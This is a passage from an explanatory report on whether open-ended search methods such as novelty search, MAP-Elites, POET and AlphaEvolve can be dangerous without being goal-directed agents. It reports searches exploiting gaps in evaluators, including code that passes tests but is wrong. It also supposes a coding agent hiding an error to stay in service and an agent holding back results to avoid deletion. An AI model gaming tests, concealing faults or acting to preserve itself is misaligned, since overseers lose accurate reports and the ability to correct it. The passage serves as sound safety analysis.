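# Can open-ended search processes be dangerous without being goal-directed agents?

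## What is open-ended search, and what does the question ask?

Christian Gagné and colleagues used a computer program to design a system of lenses. The design performed twice as well as solutions that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met the problem's formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story and 31 others, chosen from 90 that researchers had submitted. The lens program was an evolutionary algorithm, a method modelled on breeding. Open-ended search, which grew out of the same tradition, is a family of methods for producing new and increasingly complex things indefinitely, with no final target.

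A search process is a procedure that generates candidates, evaluates them and uses the results to generate more. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The task is to draw as many lines as possible between pairs of 50 points without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. A program can start from a random drawing, add or remove one line at a time, and keep the changes that raise the drawing's score, which is the number of lines minus a penalty for forbidden shapes. The search space is the set of everything the program could generate. Fifty points make 1,225 pairs, each either joined or not, so this space holds 2 to the power 1,225 drawings, a number with 369 digits. No computer can check them all, so earlier results have to guide the search.

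An evolutionary algorithm is a search that copies candidates with variation and selects which ones to copy again. The candidates are data structures, and variation can be as simple as changing parts of them at random. Engineers usually base selection on a fitness function, a score that reflects what they want. For example, someone who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, then copy the controllers whose robots got farthest. An evaluator is any test, simulator, model or person that scores or filters what a search generates. In this example, it is the simulator that runs the robot and measures the distance. An artefact is anything a search outputs, such as a program, a design, a molecule or an agent.

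A search can produce high scores without producing what its designer hoped for. In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call the selection pressure that a designer builds into a search its *explicit incentives*, and what the designer hopes to get the *ideal objective*.

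Most evolutionary algorithms run for a couple of days and then settle on a solution or get stuck. Open-ended search is modelled on life on Earth, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, compare to a single run of an algorithm that produced all of nature and never seems to end. They acknowledge that nobody had yet built an algorithm that met this standard. The best methods they knew of stopped producing anything interesting within days, because a maze has only so many places to go and a robot only so many sensible ways to walk. In nature, solutions create new problems. For example, trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made giraffes possible. "Open-ended" is therefore best read as an ideal that actual systems meet to different degrees. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*,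 use a formal definition based on what an observer can predict. They also place current systems on a continuum and say that fully open-ended ones are not yet in wide use.

The other term in the title question is "goal-directed agent". This is a system that chooses actions for their expected effects and would choose differently if those effects changed. A commuter who takes the bridge to get to work is one: close the bridge, and the commuter takes another road. The robot-breeding program looks different. It copies the controllers that walked farthest because the selection rule requires it, and at no point does it forecast what their offspring will do. Evolution, as Lehman and colleagues put it, lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. (The line is less clean than this makes it sound. Change the fitness function and the whole run ends up somewhere else, which looks a little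 like choosing differently.)

### No objective, or no agent?

People who call a search "aimless" may mean that it has no objective, so nothing in it specifies an outcome to reach, or that it has an objective, perhaps a very exact one, but is not an agent. People often switch between these two meanings when they argue about danger. The lens program is aimless only in the second sense, because it had a precise specification, which it met.

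Whether a search has a target matters because it changes what we might worry about. We may reasonably worry that nobody can predict where a search without a target will go, whereas the natural worry about a search with a target is that somebody specified the target badly. Neither worry automatically applies to the other kind of search, and neither depends on the search being an agent. Five cases show how one of the two claims can be true when the other is false.

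| Procedure | What settles which candidates get copied | Does it have an objective? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | Nothing; each candidate is a fresh draw | No | No |
| Novelty search | How differently a candidate behaves from earlier ones | No fixed target, only a pressure to differ | No |
| Quality-diversity search | The best score within each kind of behaviour | Yes, one for each kind | No |
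| Optimisation of a fixed score | The score | Yes | No |
| Natural selection among self-copying programs | Which programs manage to copy themselves | None that anyone wrote down | The process is not; the programs need a separate judgement |

Random generation is the limiting case. Strictly, it is not a search process, because nothing that happens to one candidate affects the next. This report includes it because critics sometimes suspect that search without a target amounts to random generation. Stanley and colleagues answer this objection for novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. They argue that novelty search needs real information about what each candidate does, which random generation ignores.

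Novelty is, in a sense, the objective of novelty search, but what counts as novel changes as the search runs. A gait that scores high at first scores low once the archive, the store of past candidates, is full of similar gaits, and no particular gait would complete the search. Quality-diversity search adds a fixed standard. It keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour, such as the fastest hop and the fastest crawl. A search that uses a single score and ignores variety is like the lens program.

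Unlike the other examples, natural selection among self-copying programs uses no score. Programs persist if they copy themselves successfully. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, small programs copy themselves within a shared computer memory. Ray wrote the first replicator by hand. Parasites that exploited other programs then evolved, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

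A search with "no objective" still favors some directions over others, unless it only generates candidates at random. Searches differ in how closely the directions they favor match what a person wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that in directed search, where a formal objective defines the desired outcome, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the ideal objective directly. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which creative forces might eventually produce something good. They compare the designer to an economic regulator, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

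The grid classifies procedures, but it doesn't show that a procedure that is not an agent may still produce agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each one a language model with tools and surrounding code. At every step a rule picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, and the parent rewrites its own code to make a new agent. Over 80 steps the best score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The rule for picking parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed, and no agent could edit it. The outer loop is as mindless as the robot breeder's, but agents produce the variation and are among the products, so any disaster that came out of such a system would be hard to describe as agent-free.

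### From artificial life to AI safety

The idea of open-ended search began in artificial life, a field that builds computer worlds to study lifelike processes. The builders of worlds such as Tierra and Avida hoped to see an explosion of complexity rather than to solve a particular problem. In a 2017 essay, Stanley and colleagues describe how the early results fell short of such hopes. Mark Bedau proposed statistics in 1992 for measuring how open-ended a world was, and a world called Geb later passed the most demanding version of the test, though it was clearly still far from matching nature. Novelty search then extended the idea beyond miniature ecosystems, since researchers can apply it to robots, mazes or almost anything else whose behaviour they can compare. Quality-diversity methods followed. On safety, the 2017 essay is brief and rather hopeful, suggesting that it might be easier to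 find the conditions under which humane values evolve than to define such values mathematically.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, applied the programme to machine learning. He defines an AI-generating algorithm as one that learns how to produce general AI. It would search for neural network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate its own training environments. His main evidence that this can work is that Darwinian evolution, "a remarkably unintelligent algorithm", produced the human mind. He adds that the outer loop need not be evolutionary, since gradient-based methods might also work.

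Clune also acknowledged that the approach is by definition an attempt to create "a runaway process" that leads to intelligence superior to our own, and that the first person to succeed might not realise it until afterwards. He worried that a competitive simulated world would breed violence and deception because they help an AI to survive there. He published anyway, on the grounds that technology does more good than harm and that society is better off knowing about this path. In his account, the search is dangerous because of the minds it might make.

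The following year's paper by Ecoffet and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the first to examine how open-ended search bears on AI safety. It too concentrates on searches that produce agents, but one passage describes two imagined societies trying to develop a technology, one with free and fully shared research and one under tight central control. The free society makes more progress, but it also risks publishing better methods of making biological or nuclear weapons. That danger would exist even if the research process had no goals and none of its discoveries were agents. Sheth and colleagues are primarily concerned with agentic systems built on language models, but they illustrate unpredictability with a series of scientific discoveries, some of which might enable dangerous pathogens. Both papers give these examples only in passing, and neither explains how a search without agents could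 do serious damage.

### Why the matter is practical now

For most of this history, the variations were random. Random changes usually break a computer program, which limited what a search over programs could find. Current systems have a language model write the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the practice to Evolution through Large Models, a method published in 2023, and *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) lists FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as well-known systems that work this way.

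AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the high scorers become the parents of the next round. For the problem of the 50 points, the system would evolve programs that produce drawings, instead of adjusting lines in a drawing. In the mode Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, it would evolve programs that themselves search for drawings within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. A single slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several, and setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average.

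This kind of search is now used outside research groups. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced that Google had opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026. A customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The payments company Klarna reports that its run went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and found rewrites that no engineer would have tried. Finding such unexpected solutions makes the search attractive, but it also raises concern. InfoQ (2026) warns that such a search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by returning fast code that is wrong in ways the tests do not catch. Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, reports that it has seen changes in its own systems pass benchmarks and then fail in deployment.

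AlphaEvolve optimises scores that its users fix in advance, so it belongs in the fourth row of the grid, and its success is not evidence that anyone has achieved open-endedness. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that language models even narrow the search, because a model that repeatedly rewrites programs may steer them towards the familiar forms in its training data. Having a language model in the loop also makes it harder to be confident that the loop contains no agent.

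### What would count as a yes

The answer to the title question is yes if a search could cause serious harm that can be explained without an agent in the search or among its products. A case counts if we can explain how the harm came about without mentioning what the search or its products were trying to achieve. Nearly every such explanation will include people, since somebody has to build the search, run it and use its products. These people are agents, but they don't disqualify a case because they are not part of the search or its products.

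The 20-metre lens can be explained without an agent, but it was not dangerous, because anyone who looked at the design could see that it was useless. Suppose instead that a search returns faster code for a hospital's dosing pumps, but the code miscalculates doses for a few unusual patients, and the tests include no such patients. If people die, the selection rule, the gap in the tests and the decision to install the code fully explain their deaths. If the search had produced a coding agent that hid the error to keep itself in service, the explanation would have to include the agent, and the case would not count as danger without one.

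## How can a search without a target find things that work?

The dosing code in the hospital example is dangerous partly because it works for most patients. If it failed for everyone, nobody would install it. It is easy to see how a search that selects code for passing tests could produce code like this. Novelty search selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, so it is much harder to see why it would produce anything useful.

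Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, described novelty search in full and compared it with ordinary fitness-based evolution. Novelty search did better in most of their tests, once by a very wide margin, but failed badly in one. That failure is the best guide to why it works in other cases.

### How novelty search scores a candidate

Before a run, someone decides which features of a candidate's behaviour to measure. For a robot in a maze, this might be just the spot where the robot stands when its time runs out. The measured features form the behaviour space, and each candidate is a point in it. The archive holds past behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. A new candidate's score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, which may come from the archive or from the current population:

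ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and dist is the chosen measure of how much two behaviours differ. Experimenters choose k by trial and error.

Suppose that behaviour is a single number, that k is 2, and that past behaviours lie at 0, 1 and 2. A candidate at 1.5 is 0.5 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, 1 and 2, so it scores 0.5. A candidate at 6 is 4 and 5 away from the same two neighbours, so it scores the average, 4.5, and is far more likely to become a parent. The behaviour at 6 is no better than the one at 1.5, and the advantage of being near 6 soon fades. Once 6 is in the archive, a newcomer at 6.2 scores 2.2. Once 6.2 is there too, a candidate at 6.1 scores only 0.1.

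In each round, the program runs the new candidates, scores them and breeds from the highest scorers. Any candidate whose score passes a threshold goes into the archive. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm can stay the same.

Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for novelty does not amount to trying everything, because there are far fewer behaviours than designs. Infinitely many neural networks could control a maze robot, but if behaviour is defined by the robot's final position, all the networks that leave it in the same corner count as one behaviour. Physics narrows the options further. A two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways, and once the archive contains those, a robot that totters forward for a few steps is new. Lehman and Stanley also used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds parts, so simple behaviours tended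 to turn up before complicated ones.

### Deception and the maze experiments

A fitness function usually measures how close a candidate is to the goal. This can mislead a search when the route to the goal first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap, which you can escape only by pushing your fingers together, though that looks like the opposite of progress. They call a problem *deceptive* when following the score leads a search into dead ends. The intermediate results a search must pass through are its *stepping stones*, and they may look nothing like the solution.

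The working definition of deception counts a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm doesn't reach the objective in a reasonable time. Deception defined this way can't explain why a search failed, because it only restates that the search failed. In the mazes, though, you can identify deception without running a search, because the map shows the dead ends that run close to the goal.

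The robot in these mazes had six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. Under fitness-based search, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. Under novelty search, its score depended on how far it finished from where other robots finished. A control condition gave robots random scores. All three conditions used NEAT with the same settings, and each run had up to 250,000 evaluations, each a trial of one robot.

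| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 18,274 evaluations on average | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 56,334 evaluations on average | Solved in 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | Solved in 39 of 40 runs, after 35,109 evaluations on average when successful | Solved in 3 of 40 runs | Solved in 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two walls removed | Solved in 5 of 100 runs | Solved in 2 of 100 runs | Not part of the test |

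In the hard maze, a robot had to pass through areas far from the goal to reach it. Fitness-based search did no better than random selection in this maze, so distance to the goal was useless as a guide. Novelty search did not use that distance and solved the maze almost every time.

The last row is the failure. With two walls gone, robots could wander off into empty space and stop at a slightly different place each time. Each of these robots was novel, and none of them had to learn anything about mazes. In the closed maze, by contrast, the easy stopping places soon fill up, and after that a robot can end somewhere new only if it can steer around walls. Selecting for difference then selects for navigation as well. So novelty search finds things that work when doing something new takes skill, and it loses its advantage when novelty is cheap. (Fitness-based search did no better in the open maze,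 so this is no argument for going back to it.)

These experiments also have a target, but it is outside the selection rule. The experimenters checked whether each robot had reached the goal so they would know when to stop, and they chose to measure final positions because the task was to reach a position. The experiments show that a search can reach a goal that plays no part in selecting parents, although someone still has to recognise the useful result.

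Mazes might suit the method unusually well, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for fitness-based search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. In more than 40 per cent of its runs, fitness-based search settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. Early on, a robot that falls a long way forward can outscore one that is just beginning to swing its legs in rhythm, so fitness-based search discards the rhythmic movement. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later compared search methods on robot mazes and found a similar weakness in search by objective, which never solved the maze the paper classed as very hard.

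Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It has no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary optimiser to refine its rough solutions.

### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity search builds that polishing into the search itself. A widely used version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, present as a way to find the best solution of every type. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. The algorithm then runs as follows:

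1. Generate some random candidates, measure their performance and features, and put each one in the cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, keep the better performer.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a varied copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features.
4. Put the copy in its matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse performer. Otherwise discard it.
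5. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

Suppose a tall, heavy robot has a short, light offspring that runs at two metres a second. The offspring competes only with the current holder of the short, light cell. If the holder runs at 1.5 metres a second, the offspring replaces it, even if the offspring is slower than its own parent. A slow robot can therefore survive for a long time in a cell that few others reach, and its descendants may do well in other cells. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches for each cell did.

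That experiment evolved pictures, as *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* recounts (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019). The program kept the best picture for each category that an image-recognition network could recognize. The ancestors of a convincing picture in one category had often been the best pictures in other, apparently unrelated categories. A search for that one category alone would have discarded those ancestors.

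Some cells may stay empty because a robot of that height and weight is physically impossible or because the search never finds one. Mouret and Clune published their paper as an early draft and called its experimental results preliminary, but the algorithm doesn't depend on those results.

### Letting the tasks change too

Novelty search and MAP-Elites work in a fixed environment. Once robots have stopped at every place in a maze, there is little new left to find in it. One remedy is to let the mazes evolve alongside the robots.

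Brant and Stanley searched without a target using minimal criterion coevolution, which Wang and colleagues describe as a forerunner of their own method. It keeps a population of mazes and a population of neural networks that steer robots through them. It makes varied copies from both populations and tests each copy. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. The method doesn't rank the candidates that pass, and it needs no behaviour measure or archive. Even so, in a single run the mazes became more complex and the networks continued to solve them.

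Wang and colleagues point to two weaknesses in the method. Nothing pushes a network to get better at a maze it can already solve. The method also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little practice, so difficulty can rise only by drift.

Their algorithm, POET, deals with both. It pairs each environment with an agent. In their experiments, the environments were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and the agents were neural networks that controlled a two-legged walker. The program started with flat ground and then repeated three operations. First, it made altered copies of courses whose walkers scored at least 200 points. It kept only copies on which a walker scored between 50 and 300, so that new courses were neither too hard nor too easy, and gave priority to those unlike the existing courses. Second, it trained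 every walker on its own course. Third, it regularly tried walkers on one another's courses and replaced a course's walker whenever another did better there. When there were too many courses, it removed the oldest.

To test whether the detours mattered, Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each with the same optimiser. A score of 230 counted as success. The best of five attempts on each course scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, and the directly trained ones had learned to stop in front of the hard obstacles. One put a foot into the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. In a second comparison, walkers trained on courses that changed gradually and directly into a hard one also failed on many of POET's challenges.

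The test somewhat favours POET, because the courses came from those it had already solved. It shows that some skills are easier to reach by a roundabout route that nobody planned, but not that POET could have solved a hard course chosen by someone else, and POET has no way to aim for one. The world was also small, since each course was described by a handful of numbers, each with a maximum. A follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), concedes that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

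### Does novelty search cover everything?

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* that, in the long run, novelty search comes to resemble uniform random search in behaviour space. It is as if the search picked a behaviour at random, with every region of the space equally likely, and then built a candidate that behaves that way.

A search program can change a candidate's behaviour only by changing its code or design, and the relation between design and behaviour is complicated. Many randomly generated designs may behave in much the same way. Novelty search corrects for this by giving low scores to candidates in crowded regions of behaviour and high scores to those in sparse regions, so the next parents tend to come from the regions it has explored least. A search that spreads evenly across the possible behaviours also reaches any harmful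 ones among them.

The claim rests on a model that Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx checked against a standard novelty search experiment, and it concerns the limit of a long search. Later work shows that reaching that limit depends on how the search is set up. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) built a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. Two points on neighbouring coils are close together in a straight line, but a search that moves in small steps may have to go all the way round to get from one to the other. They ran novelty search without an archive, 20 times in each of four set-ups. It covered the whole spiral only when they measured distance along the curve and made mutations equally likely to go either way. In the other three set-ups, the search favoured the outer coils.

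A large archive solved the problem without either correction. The search moved outwards, then back towards the centre, then out again in smaller and smaller swings. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 behaviours were too small for this, and the search needed more than 1,000 to succeed reliably. Salehi and colleagues consider both corrections impractical in real problems, so a large archive is the remaining option, but computing novelty gets slower as the archive grows.

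Uniform coverage therefore depends on a limited space of reachable behaviours, a long run, and either a very good set-up or a long memory. The coverage is also uniform only in the features that someone chose to measure. A search that spreads evenly over final positions may be very uneven in speed, energy use or other features that were not measured.

Novelty search can also favour candidates whose offspring behave in many different ways. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, generated thousands of extra offspring from candidates in a maze task and a ball-pushing task, solely to measure how much the offspring's behaviour varied. Novelty search kept selecting parents with widely varied offspring long after it had reached the edges of the space of possible behaviours. The researchers' explanation is that what counts as novel keeps changing,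 so lineages whose behaviour changes easily have a lasting advantage.

A search can have objectives and still have no target in the sense that matters here. Wiegand, in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, finds that simplified versions of novelty search have two objectives, to spread out over the space and to pack it efficiently. They converge on a set of behaviours in which every point of the space is near some member and no two members are too close together. These objectives apply to the set as a whole and don't single out any particular behaviour.

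### Where the method runs out

Covering a space quickly becomes harder as the number of measured features grows. A MAP-Elites grid with ten intervals per feature has 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten. In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) estimated how densely a randomly growing archive packs a space. The density was about 43 per cent in two dimensions but half of one per cent in six, where the best possible arrangement reaches about 37 per cent.

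Mouret and Clune say that novelty search works poorly in very large behaviour spaces. Yet when Lehman and Stanley recorded a maze robot's position 200 times per trial, creating a 400-dimensional space, novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. Both findings can be right, because a search has to visit every region to cover a space but can find a way through a maze while leaving nearly all of the space unexplored, especially if it starts with simple behaviours.

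Choosing the right features to measure may matter more than keeping their number down. Doncieux and colleagues note that if a maze robot's behaviour were measured by its final orientation instead of its position, a robot spinning on the spot could produce every possible behaviour without exploring the maze. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into 16 squares and ignored differences within a square, novelty search still succeeded, though it took about three times as long. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze then counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal, so a robot in a dead end could keep the search from recognising a useful stepping stone as new.

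A designer therefore has to know something about the task before the search begins. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) makes this point about hand-designed behaviour spaces and tries to have the program learn the space instead. *Agent Spaces* (2021) treats this reliance on the designer as a basic flaw, because the exploration, the diversity and the eventual reward all depend on the designer's beliefs.

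Even a well-chosen measure of novelty doesn't show when further novelty is no longer worth having. After a robot has reached the goal, novelty search can keep producing robots that stop a few centimetres away from all the earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming, and they leave the gap between new and interesting to future research.

### Language models as proposers and judges

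For a long time, people filled that gap. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness), which uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. An agent learns from a large pool of tasks, and the system tracks which ones the agent is getting better at. This screens out tasks that are impossible or already easy, but it lets through endless small variations, such as collecting four logs after collecting three. So the system also tells a language model what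 the agent can already do and asks which of the remaining tasks would be interestingly different. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor, has no fixed pool. A language model writes the code for new simulated environments and for the tests of success. A model then compares each new task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds too little.

Using a language model to judge what is interesting makes it possible to search where nobody can write down a useful distance between behaviours. It doesn't remove the human choice that *Agent Spaces* criticises, since the model's judgements are based on text that people wrote. It also makes that choice harder to inspect, because anyone can read a formula based on final positions and work out what it leaves out, but people may discover a language model's blind spots only after the search has encountered them.

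Language models also propose the variations in many current searches. Ren and colleagues say this drastically reduces the space of changes worth trying. In older self-improving systems, that space included vast amounts of low-level code or raw network weights. The reduction helps open-ended search, but it may also be the narrowing that *Mutation Without Variation* warns of.

AlphaEvolve and similar systems use language models to propose programs, but not to judge which ones are interesting. The user's evaluator judges the programs, and each prompt shows the language model some earlier programs and their results. The database that stores those programs borrows from MAP-Elites and also keeps several populations partly separate so that they don't all converge on the same idea.

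AlphaEvolve keeps unusual programs because their descendants may score higher. Its varied archive and surprising programs can make it look like open-ended search, but a program that did something fascinating and irrelevant to the score would have no lasting value to the run. If the score reached its theoretical maximum, the run would be over. An OMNI-style search has no such end point, because each task the agent masters changes what counts as interesting next.

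Some recent systems fall between search with a fixed score and search without one. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores its coding agents on a fixed benchmark but also builds new agents from weaker ones in its archive. ShinkaEvolve is closer to AlphaEvolve, which searches with exact scores. AlphaEvolve's 2025 mathematical results are much stronger than anything found in a robot maze. The demonstrations described here of search without a fixed score come from mazes, walking robots and simulated tasks, where a bad idea does no harm and a person can easily see what the search has found.

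## Is the search itself an agent, and does it produce agents?

POET's walkers learned to cross wide gaps by first learning other obstacle courses, which nobody chose for that purpose. Whether the search itself literally chose them depends on what an agent is, and nobody has settled that. *Defining optimization*, a page about research on the foundations of agency, states that even "optimizing system", which sounds like a more modest idea, has no accepted formal definition, though people tend to feel that they can recognize one.

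### Testing the process

Daniel Dennett gives the most generous account of agency in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We take the intentional stance towards something when we predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Most people play against a chess program this way. They have never seen its code, but they expect it to save its queen. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts a thing's behaviour in many circumstances, then the thing really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. Natural selection meets this test fairly well. Biologists tend to get a good answer when they ask why a bird's bones are hollow as if somebody had picked the design to save weight, and Dennett willingly talks about Mother Nature's reasons.

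Novelty search is poorly described as an agent that wants novelty. A person who wanted novelty and had already been everywhere in a maze would leave the maze, or at least start to care about something other than final positions. The program instead keeps collecting robots that stop a few centimetres from earlier ones. To predict that, you have to know the scoring formula, and once you know it, assuming that the program wants new things doesn't help you predict what it will do.

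In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. He thinks biologists can justify treating a fox as an agent if its traits work together towards a single overall goal. He is much more sceptical about treating natural selection as an agent that chooses among variants, because such an agent should pick what is best by some standard, and selection doesn't reliably raise even the average reproductive success of a population. For example, when trees compete for light, a taller tree shades its neighbours, so selection favours height until the whole forest is tall. An agent choosing on behalf of the forest would have little reason to pick this outcome, since every tree now puts energy into a long trunk and none gets more light than before.

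The forest gets into this position because each tree's success depends on what the other trees are like. Novelty search relies entirely on the same kind of dependence. Wiegand found that simplified versions of novelty search converge on an evenly spread set of behaviours, so the process does have a state that it approaches. But no step of the program compares possible sets and picks the one with the better spread.

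In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski looks at how optimizers work inside and objects that people use the word for two different kinds of process. A selection process makes a candidate, evaluates it and tries again, and only its final output matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world and can't undo a turn, so every decision matters. Demski classes natural selection as a selection process but admits that it also looks like a process in which each outcome matters as it happens.

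The clearest agents in this scheme are controllers with a selection process inside, though Demski suspects that things become agent-like somewhat before this point and mentions plants as a hard case. A chess program can't take back the moves it plays, and it chooses each one by searching through many imagined moves. A robot-breeding program, by contrast, isn't committed to any body it tries. It tests a body by building it, records whether it falls over, and then builds another.

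The breeding program does test its bodies in a simulator, which is a model of the world, and this makes the search more like an agent's planning. Suppose the same program ran in a real robot, bred candidate movements in simulation for a tenth of a second, and sent the winner to the motors. The robot would then be choosing movements for their predicted effects, and the search would be how it plans. When the identical program runs on a researcher's computer, it produces a file, and the researcher decides what happens next.

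Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* starts with optimizing systems rather than agents. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If you overwrite the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at the same answer. A growing tree is also an optimizing system, but Flint says it is not a goal-directed agent.

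A search with a fixed score fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system well, because the run usually recovers if someone scrambles half the population. Novelty search fits if we take its target to be an evenly filled behaviour space. If someone deletes part of the archive, those behaviours count as novel again, so the search fills the gap. A perfectly open-ended search would fit worst, because it is not supposed to settle into a small set of states. A search therefore becomes less of an optimizing system under this definition as it becomes more open-ended, which is a reason not to use the definition as a measure of danger.

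Flint treats the step from such systems to agents as a matter of degree. A barrier will stop a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Novelty search gets past some barriers, including the dead ends in the hard maze, but a full hard disk will stop it because it has no way to free up space.

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test for agency, in which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, over ground that may be icy. An experimenter changes where the cheese tends to be, or how slippery the ground is, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. A ball fails this test because it rolls downhill wherever the cheese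 is.

A plain search responds only to the effects that its evaluator measures. The robot-breeding program's actions are presumably its choices of which controllers to copy. If we change gravity in the simulator so that long strides end in falls, the program will end up copying controllers that take short strides, so it seems to adapt its actions to their effects, as an agent would. Suppose instead that the simulator stays the same, but the engineers have resolved to delete the program after the run if any walker covers more than ten metres. An agent that knew this and had anything to lose would hold its walkers back, but the program, given the same random seed, will produce exactly the same walkers as before.

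Even the response to gravity is less impressive than it looks, because the program doesn't predict that long strides will cause falls. It copies some controllers with long strides, they fall, and it discards them for their low scores. Someone could also argue that the walker adapted, if breeding counts as part of how a walker gets its behaviour. To apply Kenton's test, we first have to decide what counts as the system, and for evolutionary algorithms there are at least two reasonable choices.

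The accounts disagree about whether natural selection can be treated as a reasoner, which Dennett accepts and Okasha mostly rejects, and about whether agency comes in degrees. They agree more about what a plain search lacks. It has no foresight, because it discovers the effects of a change by making it. It has no model of the world beyond any simulator the engineers supplied. It also has no stake in its own continuation, because nothing in how candidates are scored or copied depends on whether there will be another round. Much of the worry about AI agents rests on instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay running and gather resources, but a novelty search has no such reason.

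Foresight is the least certain item on that list. Demski points out that some existing algorithms model how scores vary across the search space, and that when each evaluation uses a lot of resources, it can make sense for a program to plan which candidates to test. Such a program looks ahead, but it predicts only the candidates' scores.

### Doesn't it want a high score?

A sceptic may object that a search with a fixed score, like a person who wants a high score, gets one by whatever route is open. An engineer can predict the search's behaviour well by saying that it "wants" to pass the tests and will cheat if it can. By Dennett's standard, wanting something just means being predictable in this way, so the search does want to pass the tests.

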